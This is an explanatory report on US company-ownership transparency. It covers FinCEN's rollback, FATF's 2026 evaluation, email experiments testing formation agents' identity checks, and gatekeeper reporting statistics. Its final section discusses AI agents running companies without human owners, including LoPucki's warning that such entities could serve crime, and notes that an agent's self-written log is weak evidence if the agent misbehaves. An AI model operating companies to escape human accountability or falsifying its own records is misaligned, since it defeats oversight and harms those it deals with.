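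FinCEN also plans to delete the information about Americans from its database in a single operation. It had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before March 2025. Its stated reasons for the deletion are privacy, information security and public trust, and Pycraft notes that many people who commented on the interim rule had asked for it. FinCEN has asked the National Archives, which decides when agencies may destroy federal records, for permission to dispose of the exempt reports. The public comment period closed on 30 November 2026, and Pycraft had found no decision by the next day. If the deletion goes ahead, a future government that wanted to restore the register would have to collect the information again.

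The rollback has spread to at least one state. New York's ownership law for limited liability companies took effect in January 2026, but it borrows its definitions from the federal law, so its coverage narrowed when the federal law's did. In December 2025 the governor vetoed a bill that would have kept domestic companies covered. Medina (2026) reports in *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* that the reforms governments promised after the leak have fallen short in New York and elsewhere.

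### FATF's verdict in December 2026

FATF and two of its regional partner bodies published their new mutual evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. Assessors had visited from 9 to 27 March, and FATF's members adopted the report in October. The grades reflect the law as of March, before the final ownership rule, but this makes little difference because the interim rule had already exempted domestic companies and, according to a footnote, that exemption became permanent in August.

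A mutual evaluation rates how well a country's system works in practice, on eleven outcomes from low to high, and whether its law contains what each of the 40 Recommendations requires. Pycraft, whose article quotes the report at length, counts nine outcomes on which the United States was rated high or substantial and 30 Recommendations on which it was rated compliant or largely compliant. Its strengths include financial intelligence, the supervision of banks, sanctions and the recovery of criminal assets.

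The other two outcomes, transparency of ownership and supervision of businesses and professions outside finance, were rated low. The United States had received the same grade for transparency of ownership in 2016. Lawyers, accountants, formation agents and estate agents still have no comprehensive duties, and the report says that the gaps in ownership information and gatekeeper regulation "create material deficiencies in the system".

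The assessors concluded that the United States "did not demonstrate" that the narrower scope of ownership reporting was still proportionate to the risks that companies pose. State registries generally don't collect beneficial owners' names, so the federal exemption leaves no general ownership register. The assessors acknowledged that investigators can find the real owners in complex cases. But the information is scattered and slow to obtain, which makes it difficult to search systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking or sanctions evasion.

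This supports part of the Treasury's case. Capable investigators with subpoenas can often identify an owner eventually, even without a register. But they first need a reason to investigate, and a suspicion report from a formation agent could provide one. In the United States, such a report will usually have to come from a bank instead.

The 2016 evaluation graded the US legal rules on company ownership non-compliant. *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the grade to largely compliant after ownership reporting had begun, and the 2026 report lowered it to partially compliant. The 2026 grade also reflects a stricter test, because FATF revised its ownership standard in 2022. Judging by the assessors' complaints, though, the exemption was almost certainly a large part of the reason for the lower grade.

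FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two kinds of monitoring after an evaluation, and gave it three years to complete a list of actions. One action is to give federal authorities timely access to accurate information on the owners of domestic companies, and to remove the exemption from reporting Americans as owners. Enhanced follow-up is separate from FATF's public list of countries under increased monitoring, and it puts considerably less pressure on the United States than being listed would. The FACT Coalition had warned that a poor evaluation could damage the country's credibility as a leader on financial transparency.

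FATF's record with the United States suggests that its criticism can help but may take years. Supporters of the Corporate Transparency Act cited FATF's harsh 2016 evaluation in Congress. The same evaluation criticised the lack of rules for gatekeepers, but Congress did nothing about that except debate the ENABLERS Act. The US government made the ownership exemption permanent in August, while a newer FATF evaluation was under way, so it seems unlikely to reverse the exemption because of the result.

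On 6 November, after FATF had adopted the report but before it was published, the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. A month later, the headline of PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) gave nearly the opposite impression. Both fairly describe a report that praises American police work and bank supervision but finds serious gaps around the people who set up companies. The three-year deadline falls in late 2029, after the next presidential election, so a different administration will have to account for any unfinished work.

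## How often gatekeepers check clients and report them

Many other countries require formation agents to check their clients, which American law does not, but sceptics doubt that this changes much. Halliday, Levi and Reuter have called the anti-money-laundering system a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with little behind it. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes them alongside two leaders of FATF itself. In 2019 FATF's executive secretary spoke of "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures that FATF expects of banks. In 2021 its president complained that most supervisors and compliance officers check that the forms are correct "but don't focus on the real risks".

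These people know the system well, but they were talking mostly about banks, and none of this shows how often formation agents ask for a passport. FATF's scores for laws on paper can't show it either. The best evidence comes from researchers who posed as clients.

### Fifty-four emails

For *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, a small early study, Sharman (2010) approached 54 formation agents in 22 countries in 2007 and 2008 as a consultant who wanted confidentiality and a low tax bill. Forty-five offered their services, and 17 of those would form the company without proof of who he was. The blog Tax Research UK gives the prices as $800 to $3,000.

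Thirteen of the 17 were in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had pressed other countries to adopt the rules. Of these 13, seven were in Britain, four in the United States, and one each in Spain and Canada. Only four of the 28 agents in reputed tax havens made the same offer.

A bank account was much harder to get. Only five of the approaches led to an offer of both a company and an account without certified proof of identity, so banks did screen out some customers whom formation agents accepted.

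Fifty-four agents are too few to reveal much about any one country, and the study could not show what makes agents more or less careful. Sharman and two colleagues designed a much larger study to find out.

### Twenty-one invented consultants

Global Shell Games is based on about 7,400 emails to providers in some 180 countries, including law firms and specialised formation agents. The researchers found the providers by searching Google for company formation and business law in every country. Nearly half of the providers were American.

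Findley and colleagues emailed providers while posing as 21 fictitious consultants. In every email they gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as limited liability, lower taxes and confidentiality. In nearly all of them they also asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. If a provider answered without mentioning documents, the researchers wrote again to ask.

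The risk varied between versions. In the baseline version, the consultant lived in a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for bribery, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions added a sentence to the baseline. In one, the consultant mentioned FATF's identification rule, in another he also mentioned penalties, and in a third he offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

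The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each provider received, as in a drug trial. With thousands of providers, careful and careless ones should be spread about evenly across the versions, so a large difference in the replies must come from the wording.

Two people classified each reply independently. A provider passed if it asked for a certified or notarised copy of an official photo identity document. It partly passed if it asked for something weaker, such as an ordinary scan, and failed if it offered a company with no documents at all. One provider that failed had told the researchers in an earlier exchange that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

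48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. Totals the team published later show that about 26% asked for some identification, 25% asked for certified identification, and 27% refused the client.

The 22% is the more reliable of the two headline figures because no reading of FATF's standards allows a provider to ask for nothing. The standards don't always require a notarised copy, so some of the providers who passed only in part may have been complying with their own law.

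American providers also raise the average share that asked for no documents. Among those who replied, 41.5% asked for none, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 providers in the American sample asked for certified identification. Those that did not ask fell short of an international standard but did not break American law. The international figure, which is much less damning, is therefore a better test of whether a legal duty works.

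### What the wording changed

The international sample produced these results, as percentages of all the emails sent in each version.

| Version of the email | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Corruption profile | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism profile | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
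| Mention of FATF's rule | 48.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| Mention of penalties | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
| Offer of extra money | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |

Providers asked the corruption profile fewer questions than the baseline, although the risk-based approach calls for more. Demands for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 15.2%, which Findley and colleagues treat as one of their most worrying findings. Much of that fall, however, comes from providers who never replied. Among those who did, about a third wanted certified documents, whichever client was asking. The safer conclusion is that providers who replied took hardly any notice of the risk.

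The terrorism profile reduced the share of providers offering to form a company without documents from 8.7% to 5.4%. But one American provider who received it still offered to form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

A provider who ignores a suspicious stranger has kept that stranger out, so it matters why providers didn't reply. To test this, the researchers sent a harmless note to every provider who had never replied, asking only whether the firm was still in business. Internationally, 91% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with suspicion. But the terrorism profile went unanswered about 13 percentage points more often than the baseline, and because the emails were assigned by lottery, this extra silence was very probably a reaction to what the email said. These providers screened the client out but left no record for anyone to inspect.

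Reminding providers of FATF's rule had almost no effect, which suggests that ignorance of the rule was not the main problem. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service to American providers worked better, reducing offers that required no documents from 11.1% to 7.6%. But the share who asked for certified documents stayed below half a percent, and more firms didn't answer. Mentioning a tax authority with real powers seems to have scared some providers off, but not to have made any of them check clients.

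Demands for certified documents fell to 14.2% when providers were offered extra money. Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant share of providers can be bribed, but the evidence is less clear than the report's summary suggests. Offers to provide the service without documents also fell, though possibly by chance, and refusals rose slightly. The extra money may have tempted some providers and scared off others. The figures don't show that providers are generally willing to sell anonymity at a higher price.

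### How many providers a client would have to ask

Findley and colleagues calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a client would have to approach before one offered a company with no identification. The count is 1 divided by the failure rate, which is the share of all emails that led to such an offer. In the international sample the failure rate was 8.4%, so the count was about 12.

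This is an average, so a client could succeed on the first email or still be looking after thirty. If each approach had an independent 8.4% chance, about two clients in three would succeed within twelve approaches. Although more than nine approaches in ten failed, this is a poor result under Kraakman's condition that a refusal must reliably prevent the wrong, because the client needs only one careless provider and asking takes little effort.

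The count was 7.8 for rich countries, 12 for developing countries and 25.2 for tax havens. In eight places, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Denmark, no provider offered a company without requiring documents. Cayman providers mostly demanded certified documents, while many Danish providers accepted weaker ones.

Sharman's small study had already shown the contrast between rich countries and offshore centres, which contradicted what most governments were saying at the time. The most likely explanation is that offshore centres had been under foreign pressure for a decade. They licensed and inspected their formation agents, which many rich countries did not. Expense can't be the main obstacle to checking clients, since poorer countries did better than rich ones.

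All these results cover only email exchanges, because the researchers would have committed a crime by signing company papers in a false name. A provider that asked for no documents in its first reply might have asked for a passport after receiving an order, and one that asked for a certified passport might not have checked it. Sharman did buy some companies in an earlier study, so at least some offers of this kind were real. The sample also consists of firms that advertise to strangers online, and providers may treat a launderer who comes with a personal introduction quite differently. The emails are a closer match for an AI agent trying to obtain a company, since it would probably also start by emailing such firms.

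### Laws compared with results, and the test repeated

In a 2022 paper, Findley, Gullo and colleagues examined whether providers behave more strictly where laws are stricter. Half of the team had scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions for every year from 1990 to 2015, on matters including client due diligence, suspicion reports and banking secrecy. The team compared the 2010 scores with how providers in the same jurisdictions had answered the emails.

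Places with stricter laws tended to have more careful providers, and the offshore centres did well on both. The paper calls the relationship relatively strong, but differences in law statistically account for 17% of the differences in behaviour, which seems modest. The legal score may be part of the reason, because it includes many rules unrelated to forming companies, such as those on exchanging tax information. A country can therefore score well without regulating its formation agents. The United States was the largest outlier, and its laws at the time fit that description.

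Findley and colleagues repeated the email test in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 new approaches. The published figures for the two rounds, shown below, are rounded and don't add up to exactly 100.

| Outcome, % of emails | First round | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Refused | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Wanted certified ID | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Wanted weaker ID | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Wanted no ID | 8.7 | 10.0 |

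After ten years of new laws on company ownership, anonymous companies were no harder to get and perhaps slightly easier. The average number of approaches a client needed to get one fell from about 11 to 10. The researchers caution against relying on such a small change, because their second list of providers was longer and compiled differently.

In the table, providers who refused and providers who wanted certified documents together came to 20.2% in the first round and 20.1% in the second, a result the paper emphasizes less. Requests for certified documents nearly halved, but refusals rose by about as much. If the two lists are comparable at all, careful providers seem to have become more willing to refuse a stranger than to check one. Refusals keep out honest clients as well as launderers, but this shift isn't a decline in caution.

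The authors guess that the reforms had so little effect because the main reform of the decade, the public register of beneficial owners, took owners at their word. Britain's register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Such a register gives formation agents no new reason to ask for a passport. Britain began to verify the identity of directors and owners only after this round, which appears to be the latest large test of formation agents. The Australian duties of 2026 and the European duties of 2027 also came too late to affect it.

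In a related experiment, the same researchers formed 12 real shell companies in places with different reputations and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open bank accounts for them, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). The level of risk made little difference to the banks' answers and even less to the formation agents'. About a third of the replies that asked for more documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a front person acting as the company's representative could apparently have used their own passport.

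Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, add that banks paid as little attention to the money on offer as to the risk. Banks were not much keener on a company with $30 million in yearly revenue than on one with $500,000, and they did not question riskier clients much more closely, so neither greed nor fear seems to explain their behaviour well. The authors think that banks may be following habit, handling each request the way they handled the last one. Habit would also explain why formation agents took so little notice of reminders about the rules.

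### Thirteen law firms in New York

Email inquiries are weak evidence of how lawyers behave with clients in person. In 2016 the campaign group Global Witness published an investigation in which a man working undercover secretly filmed meetings with 16 lawyers at 13 New York law firms. He claimed to be acting for a government minister from a poor African country who had accumulated millions of dollars and wanted to buy a house, a jet and a yacht in the United States without his name appearing. Global Witness had designed the story to arouse as much suspicion as possible.

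Only one lawyer turned him down outright at the meeting. Lawyers at 12 of the 13 firms suggested ways to bring in the money, mostly through companies or trusts that would hide the minister's name. Some said they would need to know more about where the money came from before going further.

These were first meetings, and any of the lawyers might have refused the minister after a proper inquiry. No firm took the minister on, no money moved, and American law didn't require the lawyers to report what they had heard. Global Witness had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether an honest client would have faced more or fewer questions. Still, the lawyers had far more reason for suspicion than the email recipients, and nearly all of them began by trying to help. The visits took place several years before the adoption of the ethics rule that now requires American lawyers to inquire into each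 client.

### How many suspicions each profession reports

Reporting is better documented than identity checks because financial intelligence units publish yearly counts. The figures below come from the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* for Britain, FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), and the Belgian unit CFI's *Activiteitenverslag 2025*. Percentages are shares of all reports each unit received.

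| Who reported | Britain, April 2024 to March 2025 | Netherlands, 2025 | Belgium, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 3,392 (0.39%) | 43 (0.001%) | 6 (0.006%) |
| Notaries | no separate figure | 1,052 (0.03%) | 832 (0.8%) |
| Accountants and tax advisers | 6,058 (0.70%) | 3,810 (0.12%), accountants only | 407 (0.4%) |
| Formation agents | 176 (0.02%) | 281 (0.01%) | 12 (0.01%) |
| All sources | 866,616 | 3,055,362 | 102,312 |

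The national totals count different things, so one country's percentages can't be compared directly with another's. Britain counts reports of suspicion. The Dutch total counts unusual transactions, 60% of which were reported because they met a fixed test, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, whether or not anyone suspected anything. Belgium's total includes messages from foreign units and government offices. Within each country, though, the professions that create companies supply very little of what the financial intelligence unit receives.

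Those who file reports in Britain choose their own category, so an accountancy firm that also forms companies may appear under accountants. The 176 therefore undercounts reports about company formation by an unknown amount. A new reporting system has also changed the categories, and the National Crime Agency says that figures from the old and new systems can't be compared by sector. This affects the apparent increase in British lawyers' reports, from 2,419 the year before to 3,392, given in *‘Concerning divergence’ in property crime detection* from Today's Conveyancer. The new system includes 1,104 reports from legal professionals who are neither solicitors nor barristers, which is more than the whole increase.

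Small changes in how firms report can also change the totals a lot. Reports from Dutch trust offices, which set up and run companies for clients, rose from 39 to 281 in a year because, according to FIU-the Netherlands, a few firms had reported long series of transactions one at a time. The 43 reports from Dutch lawyers came from only 12 offices, fewer than had reported the year before.

### Why the numbers are so low

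The most innocent explanation is that these professionals see less crime. A bank's software monitors millions of payments, whereas a notary may handle a few hundred transactions a year. Even a vigilant legal profession would send far fewer reports than the banks, so its tiny share of the total is, by itself, weak evidence of poor vigilance. Reporting also depends on the type of work each profession does. Solicitors handle most house sales in England, but in Belgium and the Netherlands notaries do, and they report much more than lawyers there.

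That cannot be the whole explanation, because the authorities don't regard the work as low-risk. The SRA, which regulates solicitors, notes that Britain's latest national risk assessment again rated the legal sector high-risk. In *SAR struck*, Paley describes some sectors, including "professional enablers", as "glaringly underrepresented" in the British figures.

Legal privilege must be part of the reason lawyers report so little, but it doesn't explain why formation agents, who cannot claim it, report less than almost anyone. All the formation agents in Belgium together filed twelve reports in a year.

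Ignorance of the rules probably plays some part, particularly in small firms. In December 2025 the Belgian unit held a workshop to teach accountants and tax advisers what to report and how the law protects people who report. Training alone seems unlikely to change the figures greatly, because the reminder about FATF's rule had so little effect in the email experiment. That experiment tested identity checks rather than reporting, so the comparison is loose.

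Nobody has measured how much the fear of losing clients deters professionals from reporting them. Losing one client matters to a solicitor who has only forty, and the solicitor may have known that client for years. But British law also gives professionals a reason to report. If they suspect that a deal involves criminal property, they can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead, which protects them from prosecution for laundering. Solicitors made 1,286 such requests among their 2,189 reports through the new system, or 59%, compared with 5% for banks with a full licence. Solicitors seem to report mostly when they need protection to finish a transaction, which suggests that suspicions about clients with no deal pending may often go unreported. Solicitors may also notice most when money is about to move.

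Of the explanations for lax checking and reporting, weak supervision has the best evidence. Offshore agents, whom governments license and inspect, were the most careful in the email experiment, and Zimmerman draws the same lesson from it in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. In the Netherlands, credit card companies reported 10,771 unusual transactions in 2023. Their supervisor, the Dutch central bank, then told them to report every kind of fraud, including past cases, and in 2024 they reported 421,189. The increase came from this instruction, not from a comparable rise in crime.

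The Dutch case doesn't prove that closer supervision would produce *useful* reports, though. It could just as easily produce a flood of poor ones.

### Reports that protect the sender

British law can punish professionals for failing to report a suspicion, but it protects those who report an honest client in good faith. The safe course for them is therefore to report anything doubtful and leave the authorities to assess it. Critics call this defensive reporting.

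Fear of punishment can make a reporting system worse at finding criminals by prompting professionals to send more reports. Suppose an analyst can read 100 reports a week. If professionals send 100 and 20 describe a real crime, the analyst sees all 20. If they send 1,000 and 25 describe a real crime, an analyst who picks 100 at random will see two or three of the 25. Software that ranks the reports can recover some of the loss, but only if senders explain why they were suspicious.

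Financial intelligence units follow up only a small part of what they receive. FIU-the Netherlands declared 92,043 transactions suspicious in 2025 and passed them to investigators. That equals 3% of the number it received that year, though some had arrived earlier. It has the equivalent of about 128 full-time staff, or one for every 24,000 transactions received. Belgium's unit sent prosecutors 1,334 new files, and it used material from 2,736 reports and exchanges in its files for them. Germany's unit received a record number of reports in 2025 but passed on considerably fewer analyses than before, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*.

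Defensive reporting is only one possible cause of these low rates. Half of the transactions in the Dutch total had no direct link to the Netherlands, because payment firms based there serve customers all over Europe. Belgian payment firms supply half of that country's reports, and over 90% of theirs go on to units abroad for the same reason. Reports triggered by a fixed threshold are also meant to stay in a database until somebody needs them. About half of the transactions that the Dutch unit declared suspicious in 2025 concerned people investigators already suspected, so old reports helped to complete a case more often than to start one.

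Reports from the gatekeepers themselves don't look especially defensive. Comparing the number of Dutch transactions declared suspicious with the number received in the same year gives a rough measure of how useful each profession's reports are.

| Dutch reporters, 2025 | Unusual transactions reported | Declared suspicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 43 | 33 | 77% |
| Trust offices | 281 | 193 | 69% |
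| Notaries | 1,052 | 308 | 29% |
| Accountants | 3,810 | 558 | 15% |
| Banks | 630,461 | 58,013 | 9% |
| All reporters | 3,055,362 | 92,043 | 3% |

The first two ratios are based on small numbers and could change completely next year, because one series of linked transactions can account for most of the reports in a table row. The pattern still makes sense, since a notary who reports has usually met the client and read the papers, and can explain what was odd. If anything, these professions seem to have the opposite problem from the payment firms, and report only when the case is fairly clear.

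There is also some evidence that suspicion reports in general help to keep money from criminals. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* finds that they assisted in denying criminals £230.4 million in the financial year ending in 2023, or 36% of all the assets denied that year, though investigators might have found some of that money anyway. Requests for consent have a more direct effect, because the National Crime Agency can refuse them and stop the transaction. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the sum denied in this way at a record £382.6 million in 2024–25. Neither figure shows how much came from reports by lawyers, accountants or formation agents, and both are small compared with any plausible estimate of the money that criminals launder through Britain.

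### Clients who were turned away

Defenders of the duties say all these counts miss the duties' main benefit, which is prevention. A formation agent who refuses a client may not file a report if the agent never suspected the money itself. A launderer who has heard that Jersey agents demand certified passports may never contact one. Neither event appears in the yearly figures, so a country where the duties worked perfectly might have few reports.

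Some evidence supports the argument. Refusals were common in the email experiments, and emails using the terrorism profile clearly went unanswered more often. Providers in offshore centres offered anonymous companies less often than those in rich countries, as deterrence and strict licensing together should produce. Belgium's 12 reports do not prove that Belgian formation agents stop nobody.

But the same 12 reports could also come from agents who ask no questions. Because the defence could explain any number of reports, it needs separate evidence, and that evidence is mixed. The 2020–21 emails drew more refusals than the first round, but slightly more of them also led to an offer with no documents.

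Counting refusals would help settle the matter. From July 2027, supervisors in the EU could collect the records of refusals that the new Regulation requires firms to keep and compare them with each firm's suspicion reports.

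## Companies run by AI agents in law and in practice

Every client in the email experiments claimed to be a person. American academics have debated since 2014 whether company law would allow an AI agent to run a company with no person behind it. The question also became practical in 2026, because some American businesses now form companies on an AI agent's order.

### Bayern's company without members

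The debate began with *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) by Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American form for a small business. Its owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, settles how it makes decisions. Bayern saw that this contract could hand the decisions to software:

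1. A person forms an LLC in the usual way and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular piece of software directs.
3. The person transfers the software, and any money it needs, to the company.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The software never becomes a legal person, but it decides what the company, which already is one, will do.

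The arrangement depends on the last step, which leaves the LLC without a member. The model statute that Bayern relied on, versions of which many states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. But it also lets an operating agreement override most of its rules, and the 90-day rule isn't among the exceptions. Bayern therefore concluded that the agreement could override it. For stricter states, he suggested that two such companies could each become the other's only member.

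Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that courts read a statute as a whole and in light of its purpose, and that no legislature passed an LLC law to free companies from human owners. The wording of some statutes supports his view. New York's defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Delaware's generally dissolves a company that loses its last member unless someone joins in time.

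Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that many of his critics were only predicting that judges would find some way to avoid a strange or frightening result. That is fair, but judges do sometimes avoid such results, and no court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind. Anyone who set one up today would run a real risk that a court would treat it as dissolved.

The dispute matters less for gatekeepers than one might expect, because the last step, in which the member leaves, is optional. If the member stays on and does whatever the software decides, like the front person in the earlier example, the company is an ordinary LLC and nobody doubts that it is valid.

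Bayern's full method would also be hard for a formation agent to notice. When the order arrives, the human member has a genuine passport and may look just like a delegating owner. That member withdraws later, through a private document that state registries generally don't ask to see. A formation agent who checked the client only at formation would have a file that was accurate when made but didn't show that the company no longer had a human owner.

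### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) uses the term for legal entities that no human controls, and argues that they would be most successful in crime and terrorism. The threat of prison doesn't deter an algorithm, so its advantage over human competitors is greatest in activities where that threat deters people most.

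In LoPucki's account, an algorithm would use a company mainly as an identity. Someone who receives an order from a registered company with an address has no particular reason to wonder whether a human runs it. LoPucki also wrote that American states don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't know which ones have no human controller. He thought competition between states for registrations would prevent any one state from fixing this alone.

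Some of this was speculative in 2018, when no AI system could have run a business for long. AI agents are far more capable now, but the claim about crime is still a prediction. It also gives too little weight to other ways of stopping a company. A court can freeze its bank account or order its dissolution, and an engineer may be able to switch off the software. But somebody has to find the company first, so the point about identity is the strongest part of the article. That point also supports the use of gatekeepers, although LoPucki was writing about company law. The federal ownership register might have addressed part of the concern if the Treasury had not exempted American companies from it.

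### The case for a legal form

In 2023 the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who founded the AI compliance company Norm Ai, published *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* in *Science*. They argued that several states' laws do not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

Three years later, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, called for a new kind of company made for AI agents. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, whose office registers the state's companies. The two argue that a ban would fail and that a recognised legal identity would make an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". A person harmed by an agent would know whom to sue, and there would be money to pay the damages.

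Werbach's *Agents, Inc* describes the problem such a form is supposed to solve. Before the law can work, someone has to identify the responsible actor, trace the cause of the harm, establish who authorised it and make sure funds are available. When an AI agent acts, all of this may be missing.

LoPucki would presumably reply that a company can hide an agent as easily as reveal it. Both views can be right, because the new form would disclose a company's AI manager, whereas an ordinary LLC conceals the agent behind it. The benefit therefore depends on who chooses the new form. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that AI commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure unless the United States offers a legal form that keeps it accountable. But an operator willing to make that move to escape the law is unlikely to apply for a form that brings supervision and an official file. The proposal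 looks most useful for honest businesses that want certainty about liability, and least useful against the agents that worry LoPucki.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

A 2025 resolution asked Delaware's AI Commission to draft legislation, which Delaware News describes as a way to test AI agents in corporate governance. The result is the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft from 2 June. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. The trial would last 30 months, and no single test could run longer than 24 months.

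An AIC's manager would be an AI agent that works without routine human supervision. The AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking. It would have exactly one member and would dissolve if it lost that member. The operating agreement could not change this rule, so the draft blocks the step that Bayern's method depends on. If the AI manager were removed, the member would have to run the company personally and appoint another agent within 30 days.

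A committee would decide who could take part. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, and people with experience in law and AI. Applicants would have to describe the risks to the public, disclose any criminal convictions of their key staff, and swear that they could switch the AI agent off. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide.

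The member would have to keep the company funded. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital, and the AIC would need at least that much in cash or similar assets. Its total assets would also have to exceed its debts plus the minimum. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $250,000 in debts and $400,000 in assets, including $120,000 in cash, would pass, because it would need more than $350,000 in total assets. If its debts grew to $310,000, it would need more than $410,000, so the member would have to add over $10,000.

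In return, the member would generally not be liable for what the AIC did, provided the AIC had enough capital at the time. The protection would not cover a member who used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or who let it do business they should have known was outside its stated purpose. In Spotlight Delaware, the principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, compares this protection with that of any limited liability company and says it would be the reason to take part.

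Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the protection too generous and poorly justified. It may be less generous than it looks. A large court judgment against an AIC would push its debts above its assets. Read literally, the draft would then require the member to add money and let creditors enforce that duty. The drafters may not have intended this result, but it would give the member a strong reason to monitor the AI agent.

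The AI manager would have to record each of its actions in a signed log, but because the agent writes the log itself, it is weak evidence if the agent is misbehaving. A more useful requirement is that the participant must keep the agent's inputs and outputs for two years after the trial, and officials can demand to see them.

Before dealing with another business, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that it is part of a temporary test, that the state doesn't endorse it, and where to complain. Its name would also have to contain "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. The draft allows tests only with counterparties that are entities, which excludes individuals, so it seems an AIC could not sell to consumers. If an AIC tried to hire an accounting firm, the firm would learn at first contact that an AI agent managed the AIC.

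The public could see the certificate that creates the company, including the member's name and the statement that an AI agent is in charge. Applications, reports and other records that participants give the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law, although the regulators could share them with other agencies. Quinn (2026) raises this exemption as a question of transparency and accountability in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

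### What the professional who files would have to do

The draft places few duties on the lawyer or formation agent who files for an AIC. Either the member or an agent must sign the certificate of formation, and an agent must affirm that they have authority to sign. The signer affirms under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate. That information consists of names, addresses, the company's purpose and the statement about the AI manager, so a professional could complete the certificate truthfully without knowing who ultimately owned the company.

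The registered agent, which accepts legal papers for the company, would have more duties. The AIC would have to give it the name and contact details of a human representative of the member, along with instructions for notifying the AI agent, and report any change within five days. The registered agent would have to follow the Secretary of State's rules on verifying these contacts' identities. It would also need more than 50 ordinary companies as clients and a Delaware office with a human manager generally present. These conditions seem meant to keep out registered agents that exist only online or that an AI agent set up for itself.

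Neither professional would have to identify a beneficial owner or report a suspicion. This omission is serious because the member of an AIC in the trial would always be another company or trust, and Delaware doesn't ask such companies for their owners' names. The draft's general rules allow an individual to be the member, but only a Delaware entity can enter the trial. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, but nothing prevents an ordinary LLC that an AI agent already controls from applying.

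The committee could close this gap by asking who owns the applicant, since it may add questions to the application form. The draft in effect makes the committee the gatekeeper in place of the professional. That could work well for a few dozen applicants, because the committee has an attorney general to help assess them, and few formation agents have such help. The arrangement would not cover ordinary LLCs, which AI agents could keep running without telling anyone.

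### The House inquiry and the bill's status

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the plan. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer asked for details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The concern was that an AI manager could shield owners and investors from liability for harm. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee also complained of a "lack of transparency". The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

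Comer's interest in the industry's role has some basis. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the scheme argued for it alongside the founder of the company helping to build it. Delaware also has money at stake. Taxes and fees from companies supply about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to it. The draft would tax each AIC $1,000 a year.

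Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies, but Who Is Liable* (Clark, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who worked on the plan, expects the legislature to take it up in 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a tax.

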